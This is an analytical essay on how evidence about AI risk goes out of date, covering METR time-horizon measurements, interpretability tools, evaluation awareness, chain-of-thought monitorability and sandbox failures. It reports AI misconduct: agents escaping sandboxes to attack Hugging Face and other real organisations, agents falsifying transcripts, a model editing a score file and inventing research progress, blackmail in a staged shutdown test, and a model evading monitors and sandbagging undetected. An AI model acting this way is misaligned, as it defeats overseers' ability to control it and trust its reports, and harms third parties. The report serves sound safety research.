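METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference that would take over 16 months of progress if horizons doubled every 3.6 months. To judge whether the model was dangerous, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

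In November, METR published a new version of its task collection, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's researchers also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR can measure the strongest models again for now, but it had no reliable way to do so for more than six months.

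### How long a careful study takes

A time horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, mostly because runs break and people have to check for cheating. More thorough studies take longer. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That is about as long as the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The biology trial with 153 novices used mid-2025 models, and its results came out in 2026.

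If horizons double every 3.6 months, we can work out how much they grow while people wait for a result.

| Delay | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 11 weeks | 63% |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold |

Outsiders also start late. During METR's 11 weeks, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, so an evaluation of its best public model would already have been out of date. Limited access can be as much of an obstacle as limited time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

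### Why AI may be easier to study than the climate

AI researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they can pay for it, whereas climate scientists cannot rerun the last century with different emissions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had the same task, making a training script run faster, and each person was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but another team could repeat it with the next model in weeks.

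A fixed task also lets researchers compare models directly and find out whether a change in score is real without waiting decades. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

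The other advantage is that we can measure trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when we estimate how fast they are improving. The error would not cancel out if the harder tasks had stronger human testers, because it would grow with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the published data.

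Even with a stable growth rate, a forecast can be far off. METR's January data gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's roughly five hours, these imply about 18, 34 and 86 hours a year later. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The working week reported in November is near the top of her range, so her forecast was low but still useful. Nobody could have predicted the next ten months of climate research as well by extrapolating from the previous few years.

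Developers can also learn from smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a version of this measure, called perplexity, as a yardstick for all developers. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Developers can therefore use small models to predict a large model's perplexity very accurately and still not know what it will be able to do.

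AI incidents provide feedback within months, whereas the ozone hole took more than a decade to appear after the first warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI had already been moving researchers towards safety, and its *Research acceleration* says the growth in safety work picked up significantly after the company responded to the incident. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. However, people can learn from incidents only if a danger causes smaller accidents first, and a system able to cause a catastrophe might cause one without any smaller accidents beforehand.

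On balance, people can learn about current AI systems much faster than they have learned about climate sensitivity. The advantage is smaller for catastrophic risk, because that risk also depends on systems no one can test yet and because the trends come from tasks that may share a flaw.

### Does the trend hold outside the tests?

Critics have found a plausible candidate for that flaw. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the original tasks were unrealistic and the human sample was small and biased. METR itself had listed many of the ways the tasks differed from real work: a computer could score every task, few tasks penalized mistakes, and none involved working with other agents. All the measurements shared these features, so the trend could look very regular and still be a poor guide to real work.

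Developers' own records provide a partial check on time horizons based on benchmarks, meaning the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that could complete half of the tasks that take a person a working week should do far better than that on tasks of a few hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than forecasters had projected.

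Part of the disagreement may be about which success rate to use. If we take the middle of each range and fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough, using only two points per date, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that agents came to manage many more difficult tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. If so, Naam is right that the benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do unaided at work, while the pace of improvement at 50% success is not far from METR's. Which success rate matters for catastrophic risk depends on the harmful project. An attacker who can easily retry may need only occasional success, whereas a long project that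 fails at the first mistake needs reliability.

### Which findings have carried over to later models

Findings about what AI systems do relatively well or badly have held up best. METR's first study, in March 2025, found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Twenty months and several generations later, models still do worse at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. One reason to expect this gap is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them.

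Some conclusions about safety have also carried over to later models, when the testers left a margin for further development. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by copying itself and escaping control, and it applied the same conclusion to further incremental development of similar models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and the earlier conclusion still held. METR had also checked for major changes in how OpenAI built and used the model, which could not have been detected from the trend.

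Findings that a model cannot do something have quickly become outdated. GPT-5 made no real progress on the training task, but GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successor broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run after Sol had never managed to. A forecast about how well models work without writing out their reasoning became outdated even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had expected models to reach a 30-minute time horizon for such work by the end of the decade. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

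Findings about propensity are no more durable. Astra never cheated in the OpenAI tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol had often cheated, but the next model could cheat more, and there is no established trend to extrapolate.

It would therefore make sense to give each reassuring result an expiry date. If a dangerous task is ten times as long as the tasks a model can manage, and the length models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, the margin lasts about a year. If the task is only twice as long, the margin lasts 3.6 months, which is not much longer than METR's study at Anthropic took.

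### Policy when evidence goes out of date

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 30 countries, calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The second edition, published in February 2026, keeps this idea. The report's leaders had already found a yearly report too slow, and in October 2025, nine months after the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

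In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should rely more on evidence and do more to produce it. They recommend testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Governments could take these steps before the science is settled.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that companies will use the demand for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They add that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because AI companies control much of the access to their systems. If governments require strong evidence before they regulate, and companies hold most of that evidence, companies have a reason not to produce or share it. They propose that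 governments first regulate to get information, by requiring developers to document and report what they do.

The two groups disagree about how much proof a government needs before it imposes burdensome limits, but both would require more disclosure. Anthropic's redactions are a good argument for this, because they left the public unable to judge evidence that METR had already collected. OpenAI has also said that governments should require developers to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up their research. A disclosure requirement places little burden on developers and is easy to reverse, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban.

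Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think people lack a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI catastrophes. They would rely less on forecasts and more on resilience, meaning measures that limit harm whatever form it takes, such as stronger cyber defences and institutions that can respond quickly when something goes wrong. These measures are well suited to a field where evidence is short-lived, because they remain useful when a company releases a new model, and many would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be fairly harmless.

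Resilience measures are a weaker answer to the worst outcomes, because society cannot recover from an existential catastrophe or learn from it. The approach also relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly, and that this will leave time to adapt. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would not necessarily slow down an attacker, or a developer that uses its own models before anyone else can.

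## What interpretability was expected to show and what it has shown

A model with harmless aims may give the same test answers as one that hides dangerous aims. Interpretability researchers hope to tell the two apart by examining the computation behind the answers. If they could do this reliably, they could help settle whether AI systems tend to develop dangerous aims, one of the main disagreements about catastrophic risk.

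### Forecasts from 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei also thought that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before such a scan was ready.

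Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded the next month with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He expected that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe with high reliability, which he loosely defined as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still thought interpretability would be useful as one imperfect safeguard among several.

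Hendrycks and Hiscott were harsher in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that any explanation of a model terabytes in size that is short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. They called the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and advised planning on the assumption that the approach will fail.

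### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in stages called layers. The numbers are the activity of the model's artificial neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, because the model has more concepts than neurons. The model represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition.

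A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activity *x* at one layer and describes it as a sum of patterns from a long list:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the features to minimise the error in this sum plus a penalty for every feature in use, so most of the *a*'s are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers do not specify in advance which concepts the features should represent.

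The penalty matters because the same activity can have several descriptions. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts (dogs, taxes and rain) as directions 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so "taxes at strength 2" produces the same activity as "taxes at 3, dogs at 1 and rain at 1". The penalty leads the autoencoder to use the shorter description, which is usually right if few concepts are active at once. But if the text involved all three, the autoencoder would miss dogs and rain.

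Researchers then have to work out what each feature means. In the usual method, a language model reads some passages that activate the feature to different degrees and some that don't activate it, and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict how strongly new passages will activate the feature. Researchers judge the label by how closely these predictions match the real ranking.

A good average score can still mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which nearly all the features stand for particular pairs of words, and a few unintelligible features account for everything else. The labels would have an excellent average score but explain almost nothing. The researchers therefore give more weight to features that are active more often.

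A stronger check is to alter the feature and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, although it may have other effects.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to compare with the features that sparse autoencoders find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

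### Simple probes did better

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. To build one, researchers record the model's activity on examples with and without some property, then find the weighted sum of neuron activities that best separates the two groups. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a comparison of probes with sparse autoencoders on the practical safety task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

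They used 4,046 examples for training and tested the methods on 3,850 examples of a different kind. Some of these contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better on these examples, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

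The linear probe would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. The best single feature didn't fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. The autoencoder had also lost relevant information, since a probe scored 4 to 5 percentage points lower on the new prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity.

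The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, an accident that the probe might have learned to rely on. They fixed the data before the comparison, which made the task easier for the probe. They also cautioned that harmful intent may be too vague a concept for any small set of features to capture. But other teams had obtained similar negative results on other tasks, and Smith's team made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

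Probes take little compute and can monitor for dangers that people can already illustrate with examples. Developers have plenty of examples of harmful requests but no confirmed examples of an AI system secretly planning a catastrophe, so they would have to train a probe for such planning on staged examples. A probe can also detect information that is present in a model but doesn't influence what the model does.

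### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested interpretability tools on a model with a hidden aim. Researchers trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the automated systems that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because this supposedly raised its score, and it concealed the reason. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong, in a study of what auditors can discover with and without access to a model's internals. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some made productive use of interpretability.

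The exercise showed that people can uncover a hidden aim they did not plant. However, the teams knew there was something to find. A commenter on Nanda's essay also thought that methods using only a model's text were very powerful in the exercise, but suspected they would work less well on commercial models, because developers train those much harder to seem friendly. If so, access to a model's internals would matter more in practice than it did in the exercise.

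### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It lists words that a model is in a position to use, even if it never writes them. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in activity would affect the model's present and later output, and average this over 1,000 prompts. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for each word is then

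scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the activity at that layer, *J* is the average effect of a change in it on the final layer, and *W* is the model's own table for converting final activity into words.

They checked that these words affect the answer. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lens, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

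Their most striking result came from a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while it read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

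The difference is too large to be chance. In most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. Removing the patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so 7% is a poor estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office.

The lens also detected the planted objective from the 2025 exercise. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would see "reward" in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have to guess that it mattered.

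Another result suggests caution about inferring intentions from words in the lens output. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and found words such as "fake" and "secretly" there when it began ordinary programming work. Many of these words had already appeared when the model had trained only on invented documents about cheating and had not yet practised on the tasks, so they may partly reflect what it had read.

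### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has also applied the lens to tests from its audits of commercial models. In one, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model received invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model left this out of its answer and instead reported research progress that it had made up. Someone reading only the answer could not tell whether the model was hiding bad news. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

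Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives another example, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false numbers. The misconduct was already visible in the model's actions, and the lens added evidence that it was deliberate. These cases show that interpretability can help explain suspicious behaviour, but not how often it would find a problem that the other tests had missed.

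### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Hendrycks and Hiscott recount a well-documented mistake involving BERT, an early language model. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and found a compelling pattern. When they repeated the search in another collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences, which showed that their first explanation of the neuron was wrong.

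Even with a varied collection of passages, a reader can miss part of what a feature does. If 5% of the passages that strongly activate a feature concern a second topic, someone who reads 20 of them at random has a 36% chance of seeing none about it. The label would then look right but be incomplete. The missing topic could matter a great deal if it rarely comes up in ordinary use.

An explanation can also turn out to hold only under narrow conditions. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those parts performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

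### Why absence is harder to show

Researchers who suspect they have found a dangerous mechanism in a model can test this by switching the mechanism off or strengthening it. To show that a model contains no such mechanism, they would need to know that they had not overlooked one. Nanda asks whether this would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

Amodei's figures suggest how far away that is. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A catalogue of 30 million would cover at most 3% of a billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that the mechanism depends on one feature, which is no easier to find than any other. Searching the whole catalogue and finding nothing would lower that chance only to 9.7%. If a search could catch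 90% of such mechanisms, finding nothing would lower it to 1.1%.

A mechanism that depended on 20 features would be easier to find, because there would be a 46% chance that the catalogue contained at least one of them. Someone would still have to recognise what that feature was for.

One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations address only tiny parts of a model and account for perhaps 20 to 50% of those parts. A third objected that an approximate copy might carry over things nobody had understood. The proposal is sensible for a more mature science, but at present it would leave out most of the model.

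The Jacobian lens doesn't solve this problem either. It covers only concepts with a single-word name, and the activity it describes is less than a tenth of the total. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that activity, the model labelled a Spanish passage French but continued it in fluent Spanish, without relying on anything the lens could detect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass what the lens can detect.

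Developers could also weaken the evidence from interpretability by training models on it. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which stops being informative once a model has trained on the answers. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about using interpretability results to train the models they sell.

### The forecasts so far, and the estimate of risk

Anthropic's 2027 target is not yet due, and Amodei's longer-term bet will not be settled for years. The tools have improved since he wrote, but the target depends on what share of a model's problems the tools would catch, and none of these studies measures that. Hendrycks and Hiscott now look too pessimistic about the returns from interpretability research. However, they recommended studying patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms, and both probes and the Jacobian lens rely on such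 patterns.

Nanda's forecast fits the record best so far, although it concerns systems that don't exist yet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", and the interviewer, Wiblin, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up trying to understand models completely and would work on methods it could test on current ones. He has since replicated some of the Jacobian lens findings on another model, which makes them more credible.

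None of this work estimates the probability of catastrophe, and its results give people who disagree about that probability little reason to converge. Someone who expects AI systems to hide dangerous tendencies can cite the 13 blackmail attempts, while someone who doesn't can cite the 167 runs without one, even though the scenario was designed to provoke blackmail. Both could have expected roughly this result, so under Bayes' rule neither should change their estimate much. Researchers understand models better than they did in 2025, but as with climate sensitivity in the decades before 2020, better understanding has not yet given them grounds to narrow the range of estimates.

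A more dramatic finding could change this. Amodei considered interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and thought such evidence might make it barely possible for companies to slow down. The findings of 2026 fall well short of that, because researchers had planted the hidden objectives themselves and saw blackmail only after altering the model. A commenter on Nanda's essay doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince other people unless the model had also behaved dangerously. If it did convince them, estimates of the risk could rise quickly. Estimates would fall a lot only if searches found nothing while using methods already shown to catch most problems that nobody planted.

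## False reassurance about AI systems

False reassurance is evidence that lowers concern but later turns out not to have justified doing so. An audit that finds no hidden aims in a model can give false reassurance when people overestimate its chance of finding any that exist.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. Its testers think a safe model would pass their test 95% of the time and a dangerous one only 10% of the time, so when the model passes, they lower their estimate of the danger to 1.2%. If a dangerous model would in fact recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, the estimate should have fallen only to 9.5%. The model is no more dangerous than before, but its developer may now relax precautions because it thinks the risk is about one-eighth of what it really is.

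False reassurance counts as negative learning only if someone stated a belief, new information strengthened it, and later evidence reversed it. The ozone estimates of the early 1980s meet all three conditions. For AI, a reversal is often hard to establish because the evidence against a belief about one model may come from a different model.

### Good behaviour during tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a training method had reduced covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks rules or hides information. The result was hard to interpret because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models. Covert actions increased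 when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests it does not recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the testers measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they measure 7.9%, although it behaves the same in real use. Recognising 20.6% of tests could therefore make a model look about a fifth better than it is, but it could not explain a much larger improvement unless the model recognised many more tests than its output indicated.

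Models may well distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of six models. In every model, a probe could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance, though the models may not use that information.

Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. The same paper describes one that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and broadly agreed with the company, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, the part that checks for unwanted behaviour. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

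It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control, found no systematic effect on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did act unsafely less often when it suspected a test, in 24% of those episodes compared with 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the scenarios that looked like tests may also have been easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model suspected a simulation, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

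In this case, results strengthened the belief that training makes models less covert. But nobody has shown that the trained models behave worse in real use than their test results suggested, so there has been no reversal and this is not negative learning. The case is still a reason to trust the improvement less than the raw numbers alone would justify.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Its monitorability is how well it reveals misbehaviour. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

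In early 2026, monitoring models' chains of thought began to look more reliable. OpenAI found in tests that models struggled to control their chains of thought, a result it described as "reinforcing monitorability". A model that cannot control what it writes there will have difficulty leaving out a harmful plan.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast gives a controllability score of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks.

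OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

However, the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. If it caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags for Astra would mean that it misbehaved just as often. This possibility makes the count less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra behaves worse.

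Whether this was negative learning depends on what people took the earlier finding to mean. The finding may have been correct for the models OpenAI tested and then gone out of date, because Astra has a different design, which Fortune (2026) calls a looped Transformer. But anyone who took the finding as a sign that future models would stay readable learned the wrong thing, and the reversal came within months. The researchers who had called the method fragile were right to hedge.

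Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, told Pachocki that other companies might adopt designs with still less readable reasoning, even if OpenAI did not.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Cyber tests without a model's usual safeguards are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, so developers run them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers.

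OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated its sandbox. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet and communicate in ways it should not have, but the people who handled a later incident did not understand how significant this was. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, and the cyber tests resumed.

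Within days the agents were communicating again and had reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

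This is the AI case closest to negative learning. OpenAI believed its sandbox was secure, the repair gave it enough confidence to restart the tests, and the same system failed within days. But OpenAI has not published how confident it was after the repair, so we can only infer that from its decision to resume. The company also already had some contrary evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, so poor communication explains at least part of the mistake.

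The investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that the attacking agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so a transcript that looks clean could be falsely reassuring.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months, as Rep.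 Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The belief that these tests were isolated was an unchecked assumption that no new information had strengthened, so this was an ordinary mistake and not negative learning.

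### Taking a model's word for its beliefs

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also too reassuring. In July the company judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the real systems as simulated. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

Anthropic later withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had stopped by itself in July but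 continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping in July may have been luck.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that nothing was real, and this also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

These experiments reversed a stated belief about the same models and events. On a strict reading, though, this false reassurance was not negative learning. Anthropic had announced the belief together with the evidence for it, so there is no record of new information strengthening a view it already held.

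Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside the permitted scope. In another, the model could complete its task only by probing the sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
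| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the sandbox results would have thought that Mythos 5.1 was almost free of the problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, which partly supports Anthropic's original optimism about newer models. However, Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that Mythos 5 could misbehave this severely.

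### False alarms

Evidence can also raise a concern that it later turns out not to have supported. We can apply the same three tests to these false alarms, with a fear in place of a reassuring belief.

The fear that AI would let novices make biological weapons is a good example. Models' high scores on written tests strengthened it, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices then weakened it.

A rough calculation from the trial's pooled estimate suggests that its result is about equally probable whether AI has no effect on a novice's chance of success at a typical task or doubles it, so the result gives no reason to favor either view. The result would be about a thousand times less probable if AI multiplied that chance by five. This is strong evidence against the most alarming claims about novices, but the trial tested neither experts nor models later than mid-2025, so this was only a partial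 false alarm.

Later evidence has also weakened the fear that models behave well only because they know they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. That agrees with the overall finding of *SayDo*, but it conflicts with the experiments in which removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert behaviour. The question remains open, and the answer may differ between models.

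Tests can also exaggerate danger. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This could have inflated the rates in the table above, since the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also notes that its automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

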